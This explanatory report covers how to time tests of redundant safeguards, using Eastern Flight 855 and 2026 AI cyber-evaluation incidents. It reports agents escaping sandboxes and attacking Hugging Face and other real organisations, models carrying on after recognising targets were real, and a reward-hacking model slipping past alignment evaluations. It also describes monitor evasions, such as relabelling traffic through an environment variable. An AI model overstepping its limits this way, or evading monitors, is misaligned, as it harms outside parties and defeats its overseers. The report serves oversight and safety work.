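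Staggering the tests can change a system's official grade. For systems that a plant rarely needs, IEC 61508 sets safety integrity level 2 at an average failure probability between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and the stricter level 3 at between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent. In Contini and colleagues' two-component example with a beta factor of 10 per cent, staggering lowered the average from 0.123 to 0.064 per cent, which moves the pair from level 2 to level 3 on this measure alone.

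A plant that claims the better grade then has to keep its tests apart. In the same example, with each component tested every six months, the average rises above 0.1 per cent again if the two test dates are less than about 19 days apart. This can happen without either test being late, for instance if the plant brings one forward so that the same maintenance crew can do both.

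## Tests and maintenance that weaken several safeguards at once

When one crew works on two redundant components in a single visit, it can make the same mistake on both and return them to service with a shared fault. An airliner lost all three engines in 1983 after this kind of repeated mistake. Testing also weakens redundancy more directly, by taking a safeguard out of service. Several AI evaluations in 2026 went wrong while safeguards were off.

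### Eastern Air Lines Flight 855

On 5 May 1983, Flight 855 left Miami for the Bahamas with 172 people on board and all three engines leaking oil. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) traces the leaks to a routine inspection a few hours earlier.

Two mechanics had replaced the master chip detector in each of the three engines. This magnetic plug collects metal particles from the oil, which are an early sign of engine damage. Each plug should have two sealing rings, called O-rings, to keep oil from escaping around it, although one is enough. The mechanics fitted all three plugs without any O-rings.

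The mechanics normally took replacement plugs from a cabinet in the foreman's office, with the rings already on. That night the cabinet was empty, so one mechanic got three from the stock room, which he had never done before. They came in sealed plastic with a tag marking them as serviceable. He fitted two by feel, because he couldn't reach the plug and see it at the same time, and his colleague fitted the third. Neither checked for rings. The first mechanic assumed the rings were there because they always had been, and his colleague took the tag to mean that the part was ready to use.

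A leak check should have caught the mistake. One mechanic turned each engine with its starter for about 10 seconds, and the mechanics saw no oil. Eastern's work card required this check but didn't say how long it should last. After the accident, Eastern set a minimum of 30 seconds. It also began issuing the rings in a separate packet attached to the plug, so that mechanics had to fit them.

In flight, the crew shut down the first engine that showed low oil pressure and turned back to Miami. When the gauges for all three engines read zero, they suspected the gauges. The captain put the chance of all three running out of oil together at "one in millions I would think". That estimate would have been reasonable if the engines could only have failed independently. The crew did look for a shared cause, but they looked for it in the power supply to the instruments.

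The two running engines then failed, five minutes apart. The aircraft descended without engine power for another five minutes, from about 13,000 feet to 4,000, before the crew restarted the engine they had shut down. They landed using that engine, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB later noted in a letter of recommendations that the restarted engine had less oil left than the two that failed. It presumably survived because it had spent so little time running without enough oil.

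The inspection that caused this was meant to prevent engine failures. In September 1981, the engine's manufacturer advised airlines to inspect the plugs every 25 flight-hours instead of every 250. Eastern had been inspecting them about every 90 hours and switched to every 22, so its mechanics were removing each plug about four times as often. By December, crews had shut down engines in flight on three of its aircraft after they lost oil. Eastern revised the work card and issued a training notice, but neither of the two mechanics had read the notice.

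More frequent inspections gave mechanics more chances to fit a plug badly, but that can't be the whole explanation. Eastern's director of propulsion engineering said that other airlines followed essentially the same procedure without the same trouble. The NTSB blamed the mechanics for not following the procedure, their supervisors for not insisting on it, and Eastern's management for not acting effectively on the earlier incidents.

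### Separating the work by time and by person

Airbus warns airlines about this kind of repeated error. If staff do similar tasks on redundant systems at the same time, or one person does them all during a maintenance check, the same mistake can affect every system, and the systems may then fail together in flight. Airlines can reduce this risk by doing the tasks on different maintenance visits or giving them to different people.

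Twin-engine airliners on long flights over water have only one engine to fall back on and may be hours from an airport. Section 121.374 of the American aviation regulations therefore restricts "dual maintenance" on them. An airline may not normally work on two similar critical systems during the same visit if a mistake could make them fail. If it can't avoid this, a different technician must work on each system, or a second qualified person must directly supervise one technician who works on both. A qualified person must then test the work on the ground and, where the airline's maintenance programme requires it, in flight.

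A second person helps only if they would notice what the first one missed, so using different people would not have been enough on Flight 855. Two mechanics shared the work and ran a check on the ground, yet all three engines lost their oil. The mechanics took their parts from one batch and made the same assumption about them, and the check was too short to reveal the leaks.

Staggering the work would probably have helped more. If Eastern had changed one plug a night, the first flight would have revealed the leak while the other two engines still had their old plugs and seals. But this would have required three maintenance visits instead of one, and only five of the airline's stations could do the job.

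That remedy worked in theory because an oil leak becomes obvious within minutes, but many faults in AI safeguards take longer to notice. Suppose a written procedure contains a wrong setting for two redundant classifiers. Staff following it break classifier A in January and, if nobody has noticed by April, break classifier B in the same way. The fault also persisted at the nuclear plant that replaced both its tank-level sensors without updating the calibration procedure. Staggering the dates helps only if somebody confirms that A still works before anyone touches B.

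Separate test dates help much more against one-off mistakes, such as using a bad batch of parts or an error by a tired engineer. When such a mistake affects every safeguard, it can cause long joint downtime because it happens at the start of the test interval. In the earlier worked example, a shared fault lasts three months on average with same-day tests, but a mistake made on the test day can last the full six months. If each test day carried a 0.3 per cent chance of such a mistake on both safeguards, it would add as much joint downtime as all the other shared faults together. Staggering the work would remove almost all of that added downtime, since a one-off mistake would affect only one safeguard.

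The same precautions can apply to AI safeguards, though only by analogy. An engineer might update a classifier and an action monitor in one afternoon from the same faulty template. The developer could instead update the classifier, test it with a request it should block, and have someone else update the monitor a few days later. The second engineer should work from a description of what the monitor must do, because copying the first engineer's settings would also copy any error in them.

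Waiting is risky when the update is urgent. If a new jailbreak gets past both safeguards, waiting a few days to avoid a possible mistake leaves a known vulnerability open. It then seems better to repair both at once, with a different person and a separate functional check for each, much as the aviation rule allows when dual maintenance is unavoidable.

### Safeguards that were off in the 2026 evaluations

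Evaluators often run a model without the classifiers that protect the public version, to measure how much harm it could do without filters. This removes the same protection as a test of the classifiers themselves. The timing is also worse in a cyber evaluation, because evaluators have the model attack something the whole time its classifiers are off.

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents in their cyber evaluations had acted against real companies or people. The table compares their safeguards, based on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report*.

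| Safeguard | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers | Off on purpose | Off on purpose | Off on purpose |
| Live monitoring of the agents | Existing monitors not used on these tests | Usual monitoring off | None built for the evaluation |
| Limits on internet access | Expected to work, but failed | Believed to be in place, but were not | Left open on purpose |
| Separation from the organisation's own systems | Failed | No breach reported | Held |
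| The model's own training | Some agents refused to take part, others carried on | One of three models stopped | Agents broke bounds in 10 of 122 runs |

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It left out the production classifiers to estimate the models' maximum ability, according to its technical report (OpenAI, 2026). The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, but they got out and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

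OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. The test didn't help because the agents used software flaws that nobody had known about.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which covered many of its main training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. The company had less reason to go without a monitor that only alerts staff, because it would hardly have affected the measurement, whereas a classifier that blocks answers would have spoiled it. OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI also used the incident to improve the monitors in its review.

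There had also been warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the evaluation, but those on call advised that it didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had compromised a service connected to the sandbox. They made repairs and restarted the cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were reaching the internet again the next day.

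Most of this comes from OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at the company investigating the agents' behaviour but could not query the model involved, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

#### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which a model had broken into the systems of real organisations. Three organisations were affected. The evaluations involved an outside partner, Irregular, and in each one the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. It did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither company noticed until late July.

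The misunderstanding seems to have weakened two safeguards. It left the network open and put a false statement into the model's instructions, which gave the model reason to treat real targets as part of the exercise. Anthropic had left the models' safety training in place, but training can't do much for a model that has been given the wrong facts. Anthropic acknowledges that a correct prompt might have changed what the models did.

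The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected it but reasoned away the suspicion, and an unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic cautions against concluding much from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

A later search found a fourth case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four occurred in evaluations built by the same partner. An inventory of shared causes should therefore include outside suppliers of test environments. Anthropic now requires partners to meet conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards.

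#### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI compared seven models on two simulated networks. It had switched off the developers' classifiers and left internet access open so that the models would have what a capable human attacker has. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Such actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

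The sandbox held in the sense that no agent tried to break into the institute's other systems. But it was never meant to protect people outside the institute, so it was not a backup for the classifiers against that harm. With the classifiers off, outsiders depended on the models' training and on whatever the institute's general security monitoring happened to notice. That monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. In the most serious case, the last safeguard was the target of the attack, a volunteer maintainer of an open-source project who refused to approve an agent's malicious code.

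AISI had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Follow-up work suggests that training was a weaker safeguard in some models than in others. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic replayed one of the runs from a point where it had already gone wrong. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, so one model's restraint is little evidence of another's. Because of where the replays started, the 83 per cent figure doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 would do this in general.

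### Verify the remaining safeguards first

These cases suggest that testers should verify the remaining safeguards before switching one off for a test. The check has to be specific to the harm. AISI's sandbox would have passed a check on whether agents could reach the institute's own systems, but that check would not have shown whether people outside the institute were protected.

In the worked example with staggered tests, switching off one safeguard when its test is due leaves about a 3 per cent chance that neither safeguard is working. That is about 14 times the average chance over the whole schedule. A quick check that finds 70 per cent of faults would reduce the 3 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

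If the check finds that nothing reliable remains, the developer needs a temporary substitute or should postpone the test. Live monitoring is an obvious substitute because it can work without changing the measurement much. OpenAI now requires it for all evaluations that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. AISI is also adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run, and it will no longer grant internet access by default.

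We can only infer that the rule would have helped in the three incidents, because nobody can repeat the events of July with better checks. The inference is strongest for Anthropic. Someone could have tested from inside the environment whether it had internet access, and Anthropic says that careful validation of this kind would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Someone other than the person who set up the connection should have run the test, because both companies had already made the same assumption.

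AISI's connection was open by choice, so a test would have found no broken safeguard and only confirmed that it was open. But anyone who had to name a verified safeguard for people outside the institute would have struggled, which might have prompted a decision to restrict access or add monitoring.

OpenAI's incident is the hardest case for the rule, because the company had verified its sandbox and it failed anyway. The sandbox would probably have passed another test of the same kind. The rule might still have helped by drawing attention to the missing monitors. After staff found the break-in on 5 July, OpenAI could also reasonably have disregarded the earlier pass and used a highly capable model, under close watch, to attack the repaired sandbox before restarting the evaluations. OpenAI warns that one round of checks is not enough, because later changes to a system can open new gaps.

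Different test dates would not by themselves have prevented any of these incidents. Even if the classifier tests and sandbox tests had been scheduled in different months, the classifiers would still have been off during the evaluations. Staggering the tests also would not have closed AISI's internet connection or revealed flaws that OpenAI's tests could not find. It might have led Anthropic to check the network before July, but only if the schedule had included the partner's environment and the check had covered the open connection.

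The safeguard that was off also needs a check when it is turned back on, for the same reason Eastern's mechanics had to look for leaks. The flag that switched off Anthropic's classifiers on contractor traffic went unnoticed for eleven months. A developer can limit such mistakes by making every switch-off expire automatically, say after a day, and then testing the safeguard with a request it should block.

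## How AI developers, outside evaluators and laws time safety evaluations

American nuclear plants test their generators at frequencies that a regulator has approved, while AI developers mostly decide for themselves when to test. Most of the public deadlines described below are for reports, which can come out on time and still rely on old tests. Anyone judging a schedule therefore has to know whether a rule sets a date for testing or for reporting.

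### The date of a test and the date of a report

The test date is the day someone tested the safeguard, and the publication date is the day others can first read the result. Some reports also have a coverage date, the day whose conditions they describe.

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research reviewed the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. Another might have let OpenAI's Codex agents get round security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

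The researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and their organisations published a summary on 22 October, 93 days later. If a test of this monitor were valid for 90 days, the evidence would have expired before the public saw it. OpenAI was in a better position because it received a full 61-page report.

OpenAI was expanding the monitoring while the researchers worked, and says it has since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the patches. A careful schedule would therefore list a failed test in July and, as of October, no retest by the people who found the faults.

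### Anthropic's reporting cycle

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released, plus any internal model that the company judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports.

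For each model, Anthropic's risk reports give the results of capability evaluations, the safeguards in place on the coverage date and how well Anthropic thinks they work. For example, the August *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on after-the-fact monitoring, sandboxes, blocking classifiers and evaluations of the automated monitoring. If every such section gave the date of the latest test, a reader could work out whether the safeguards had gone unverified at the same time.

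Two events call for an extra analysis between Risk Reports. One is the release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly. The other is a decision that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those models, after which Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis. Both triggers concern changes in the model, so a broken classifier does not by itself call for an extra analysis, though Anthropic promises to report noteworthy changes to its safeguards, generally in the next Risk Report.

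A change to a safeguard can go unreported for seven months, because a report's coverage date may fall up to 30 days before publication. Suppose Anthropic published reports on 1 February and 1 August, with coverage dates of 2 January and 2 July. If it switched off a monitor on 3 January, it would not have to disclose this until the August report, 210 days later. Neither report would include a fault that nobody had noticed.

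Anthropic added the coverage date in July so that staff could write more thorough reports without incorporating last-minute changes, which seems reasonable for a document meant to stay useful for months. The 30-day limit applies to the conditions a report describes, but the policy sets no maximum age for the tests behind that description. A report on conditions in January could therefore cite a classifier test from the previous June.

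Anthropic commits to red-teaming, in which testers attack a safeguard as an adversary would, and to bug bounties and threat intelligence for "continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal, set in February, of finding jailbreaks for its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants put together. Anthropic was only moderately confident of reaching this goal by January 2027, but reached it on 6 October 2026.

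An attack system that works in a day or two makes frequent tests practical, but "continually" sets no deadline, so an outsider can't show that a test is late. A red team could also spend two months on one classifier without testing the account monitoring, and still be testing continually.

Outside checks on the cycle are limited. About once a year, Anthropic will pay a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review doesn't cover outcomes, so the reviewer could confirm that a report appeared on time without testing any safeguard. Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report itself in only two cases: when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for it, and when the report both covers a model above Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and has redactions that would stop an outside researcher from judging its conclusions.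 GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but observed that they still rely largely on the company's own account.

### Why Anthropic gave up a three-month test interval

Earlier versions of the policy set a fixed interval between tests, originally three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were improving their methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed teams to run evaluations often when they could have been making them more thorough.

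The three days hardly mattered, since for a safeguard tested every three months they would lengthen the average time a fault stays hidden by a day and a half. Doubling the interval matters more, and is worthwhile only if the tests improve enough. Suppose a safeguard's routine test finds 70 per cent of faults and a full test every 24 months finds the rest. By the earlier formula for incomplete tests, if the routine test moves from every three months to every six, its coverage must rise to 82 per cent to keep the safeguard broken for the same share of the time. Above that, the slower schedule is better. This is only an analogy for Anthropic's decision, because its evaluations measured what its models could do rather than whether its safeguards worked, but the company was also accepting less frequent tests in exchange for better ones.

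Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment if a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model assessed, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with growth in the efficiency of algorithms. Having both limits protected Anthropic against misjudging the pace of progress. Version 3.4 gives the example of a year in which computing power and efficiency each grow threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, effective compute quadruples in about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit comes first. If progress were twice as fast, the compute limit would come first, after less than four months.

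Both limits governed capability assessments. Under version 2.2, Anthropic assessed its stronger safeguards when it could no longer show that a model was safely below a capability threshold. It then checked whether the safeguards would withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and whether outsiders without state backing could steal the model's weights. This order makes sense because a weak model may not need strong safeguards. But a developer who scheduled safeguard tests only this way would have no reason to retest a classifier while the model stayed the same, even though a wrong setting can break a classifier at any time.

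GovAI defends the newer policy's looser style, arguing that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic could admit to a three-day delay only because the old rule set a numerical time limit. A developer could keep its delays identifiable without rushing its staff by setting a longer maximum interval and publishing every miss.

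### Other developers and the laws

In frameworks quoted by Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind says it includes external evaluations in its risk assessments "as appropriate". Both phrases let the company decide whether and when outsiders test a model.

The same paper describes provisions from three legal texts. California's SB 53 requires frontier AI developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule", a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year for an independent audit of their compliance with the law. They must also publish a framework that includes a description of how they use third parties to assess how well their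 safeguards work. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to ensure that qualified external evaluators carry out model evaluations.

| Rule | What is due | How often | What the date applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Capability assessment | After six months of improvements or four times the effective compute | The test |
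| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Risk Report on models and safeguards | Every three to six months | Publication, with conditions no more than 30 days old |
| California, SB 53 | Summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The report to the state |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Independent audit of compliance | Every year | The audit |

Only the rule that Anthropic has replaced set a deadline for a test. The SB 53 clause requires developers to pass on assessments but does not itself limit how old they can be. An auditor in Illinois may well look at test records, but a developer could pass a March audit with classifier results from the previous summer.

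Reporting deadlines still help because they give staff a reason to produce new results and create a record that others can compare over time. But if every safeguard has to appear in the same quarterly report, developers may test them all in the weeks before it is due, because that is easiest. The evidence on all of them would then go out of date together, as it does with same-day testing. A regulator could discourage this by asking when each safeguard was last tested and when that result expires.

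### Five ways to time an outside assessment

Charnock and colleagues compare several ways to schedule embedded assessments, in which a developer gives outside evaluators the same access as an employee, usually in its own offices. The approaches differ mainly in who decides when the evaluators come.

In an ad hoc arrangement, the developer and an evaluator agree on each assessment separately, without committing to more. This is the easiest arrangement to set up and a good way to try out a new kind of review. But the gaps between assessments can be long, and a developer may be more willing to invite evaluators when it expects good results, so a series of passes is poor evidence of how well the safeguards worked in the months between.

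With **periodic** reviews, evaluators come on a fixed schedule, for example every three months. Nobody has to decide each time that a review is needed, the developer and evaluators can reuse their security arrangements, and evaluators can check whether earlier weaknesses are still fixed. But the date may not fall when a review is most useful, and the developer can prepare for it. Repeated visits also take up staff time on both sides.

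Under **event-based scheduling**, the parties agree in advance on events that trigger an evaluation, such as a large jump in capability, wider access to tools, a change to the monitoring or a serious incident. Scarce evaluators can then focus on systems whose risk has changed and review only what changed. However, outsiders can't see most of these events, so they depend on the developer to notice and report them, and some triggers, such as incidents, come only after harm has occurred.

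A fault that nobody has noticed cannot trigger a retest, although the change that caused it can. A rule requiring a retest after any change to monitoring might have caught the flag that switched off Anthropic's classifiers on contractor traffic, but only if whoever set the flag had realised that it affected the classifiers. Event triggers therefore work better as an addition to regular tests than as a replacement.

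For an unannounced evaluation, the developer knows the period in which a check will come but not the day. Nuclear safeguards inspectors, regulators of food and drug factories, and British food hygiene officers all make such visits. Evaluators are more likely to see normal conditions, and staff have a reason to keep standards up all year. However, a developer may need time to vet the visitors, prepare their devices and arrange their supervision, and it might have to pause a large training run.

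Under **continuous** evaluation, evaluators stay at the company. American regulators do this at banks with more than $500 billion in assets and at nuclear plants, each of which has at least two resident inspectors. Resident evaluators can follow a repair until it is finished, investigate an incident without negotiating a contract, and build up knowledge of systems that a visitor would have to relearn each time. They also cost more and may grow too close to the people they are assessing. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who don't work at the developer should review the findings from time to time.

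They conclude that AI is changing fast enough to justify continuous assessment now, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Where that isn't yet possible, they recommend periodic visits that last long enough to settle the questions that come up, with follow-up after major events. One investigation gives some support for allowing enough time. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but spent six because they needed to clarify questions and fill gaps in their data. The evaluators would have had to stop early if they had been booked at another company on the third day.

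The case for continuous assessment is good, but each safeguard still needs its own test date and validity period. A team of resident evaluators that spends the spring on one monitor may leave the sandbox untested until the autumn. American nuclear plants have resident inspectors and still test their generators at scheduled intervals.

### What a surprise test costs

Charnock and colleagues warn that if developers can predict the date of an evaluation, they can tidy their documents or influence how staff behave beforehand. This is much like the preconditioning that American nuclear inspectors look for.

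Random dates prevent this, but they make the gaps between tests uneven, and more faults arise in long gaps than in short ones. The cost is easy to calculate. Suppose tests are due every *T* months, and the tester picks a random day within a window of *w* months centred on each due date. If faults arise at a constant rate and every test finds them, a hidden fault lasts on average

*T*/2 + *w*²/(12*T*).

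| Window around each due date | Average time before a fault is found | Longest possible gap between tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed dates) | 3.00 months | 6 months |
| 1 month | 3.01 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 3.13 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 3.50 months | 12 months |

When tests are six months apart, picking each date at random within a one-month window adds less than half a day to the average time a fault goes undetected. Picking any day in each half-year adds about two weeks and allows gaps of up to a year. A narrow window therefore adds little delay, but it surprises staff less because they know which month to be ready for. It also suits staggered tests, since two safeguards due three months apart would be tested between two and four months apart, which keeps most of the benefit of staggering. The validity period of each test has to cover the longer gaps, or the random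 dates will leave some days unverified.

Whether a surprise test is worth even a small added burden depends on what it tests. With notice, staff can polish a written procedure in a week or reset a classifier in minutes, but they would find it much harder to remove an unknown software flaw from a sandbox. Charnock and colleagues accept that unannounced visits add little when a target is hard to manipulate.

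A secret date also does nothing about a model that recognises tests, though realistic content can help.

When evaluators attack a monitor that is in use, they can set off false alarms, so a developer might label their traffic to let staff filter out the alerts. But everyone would then know that a test was under way, and the label might change how the monitor handles the traffic. It would be safer to keep a sealed record of the test traffic and compare it with the alerts afterwards.

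### What followed the promises to host evaluators

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer in March 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues. One METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents.

METR found that changing one environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it starts, could remove all of an agent's traffic from monitoring. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the variable changed that label. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

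If two monitors rely on that label to choose what to read, the same change disables both. Both would still pass routine tests that use correctly labelled traffic, whatever the date, so staggering the tests would not reveal the problem. An inventory of shared causes of failure should include whatever decides which traffic each monitor sees.

During the OpenAI visit in July and August, the evaluators could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

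In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing access", including desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar promise of employee-like access.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator drew criticism. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that the company named the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding are not yet settled.

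On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR staff were working in its offices too. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), there are six of them, and Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said in the article that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests are particularly useful for a schedule, because a pass in January and a failure in April are hard to interpret if the evaluators ran different tests.

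OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He hopes the pilot will lead to the fuller arrangement.

One of the four is Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether training rewards a model for undermining its own controls, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the model internally, and whether anyone could detect it in the model's reasoning. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research explain publicly what limited its work.

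If all six work full time, the four-month stay will involve about 35 times the effort of METR's three weeks at Anthropic. The team can also spread its tests over the four months, whereas the evidence from a three-week visit all becomes outdated at about the same time. But after the team leaves, nobody outside OpenAI will update its results unless there is a second phase or another assessor takes over. Amodei's promise of ongoing access would avoid that gap if Anthropic keeps it.

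### Testing before a model is finished

Developers have often given outside evaluators a model only when they were about to release it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a developer may use a model internally long before its release, and a dangerous model could do harm before any outsider sees it. The risk also depends on factors that testing a finished model cannot reveal, such as whether the company's monitors cover all its internal uses. A model may also notice that it is being tested.

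Charnock and colleagues add evidence that test results depend on when in training the test is run. While OpenAI trained its o3 model by reinforcement learning, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. Other troubling behaviour can increase during training and then become hidden, because the model stops writing down its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. An evaluator who sees only the finished model might miss it. Tests of earlier versions can run while training continues, so they need not delay a release.

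Testing earlier doesn't help if the test cannot detect the problem. Anthropic built a model called "Hacker-Opus" that sought rewards by illegitimate means and was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in the model.

To judge how long evidence will last, Charnock and colleagues also suggest that evaluators ask a developer's technical staff whether they expect today's alignment techniques to remain reliable for three, six and twelve months, and whether replacements will be ready if not. Staff have reasons to be optimistic about their own work, so their answers would need checking later against what happened. But a developer with no failure records from which to calculate a validity period could use the answers as a first estimate.

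Anthropic has since added a delay at this stage. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones.

A waiting period sets the earliest date for using a model but does not specify which tests come first. Fourteen days is long enough for several runs of Anthropic's automated attack system but too short for the searches it pays outside researchers to do. Amodei also called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, and for stronger risk assessments of models that companies use only internally.

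### Whether any rule separates the tests of two safeguards

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy does not specify when the company should test one safeguard relative to another. Under it, Anthropic could test the classifiers, the monitors and the sandbox in one week or spread the tests over half a year. The clauses quoted above from SB 53, SB 315 and the European code do not set the time between these tests either. Charnock and colleagues discuss when an assessment should take place, but not how to order the tests of redundant safeguards within it.

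That describes only these public texts, not what developers do. Anthropic's red team may already spread its work across safeguards, deliberately or because it has too few people to test everything at once. A company could also have an unpublished testing schedule.

These rules most likely set no separate test schedule for each safeguard because they were written to assess how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards as a whole are adequate. One date is enough for that assessment, so the tests tend to happen together when a model is released. A nuclear plant's operating rules are organized by equipment, so its engineers can set a separate frequency for each generator test.

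A developer could stagger its tests without breaking any of the rules described here. Suppose two safeguards protect against the same harm and each needs an outside test every six months. Evaluators could test both safeguards on each of two visits a year, or alternate between them on four shorter visits. Both schedules have the same number of safeguard tests and the same reporting dates. As in the earlier worked example, the four visits would nearly halve the average chance that both safeguards are down, provided each test can find the shared faults.

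The extra visits take more work because evaluators must prepare for each one. Charnock and colleagues say that one advantage of continuous assessment is less repeated set-up. Evaluators who already have desks and laptops at the company could test one safeguard in January and the other in April without arranging a new engagement for each.

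## Drawing up and checking a schedule for an AI system

The public rules don't specify how far apart tests should be, so a developer has to choose. The example schedule below uses invented figures and works well until a new model arrives.

### Four safeguards on a 12-week cycle

Suppose a company sells an AI agent and wants to stop customers from using it for months-long hacking campaigns. The company has four safeguards, any one of which could end such a campaign: refusal training, a classifier, an action monitor and account-level monitoring. It tests each safeguard every 12 weeks and treats a pass as valid for 4 weeks. It tests all four just before release, then staggers the first repeat tests.

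| Weeks after release | Safeguard tested | Pass counts until |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All four | Week 4 |
| 3 | Refusal training | Week 7 |
| 6 | Classifier | Week 10 |
| 9 | Account-level monitoring | Week 13 |
| 12 | Action monitor | Week 16 |
| 15 | Refusal training | Week 19 |

The same order then continues, with one test every three weeks. Refusal training is retested after only three weeks because some tests have to come early to separate the four dates. The first year takes 21 tests, one more than if the company tested all four safeguards together every 12 weeks.

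At least one safeguard always has a valid result, and each pass overlaps the next by a week. That week allows for a late test, or for unannounced tests up to half a week either side of the due date. It also means that when the company switches off one safeguard to test it, another has a recent pass. If every test can reveal a fault that disables all four, such a fault goes undetected for a week and a half on average, compared with six weeks if the company tests all four on the same day.

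The order of the tests should follow the inventory of shared causes. Suppose refusal training and the action monitor depend on the same base model, and only their tests would reveal a fault in it. In this calendar, the gaps between those tests alternate between 3 and 9 weeks, so the fault lasts 3.75 weeks on average and 9 at most. Swapping the action monitor's test with that of account-level monitoring would make both gaps 6 weeks, lowering the average to 3 weeks and the maximum to 6.

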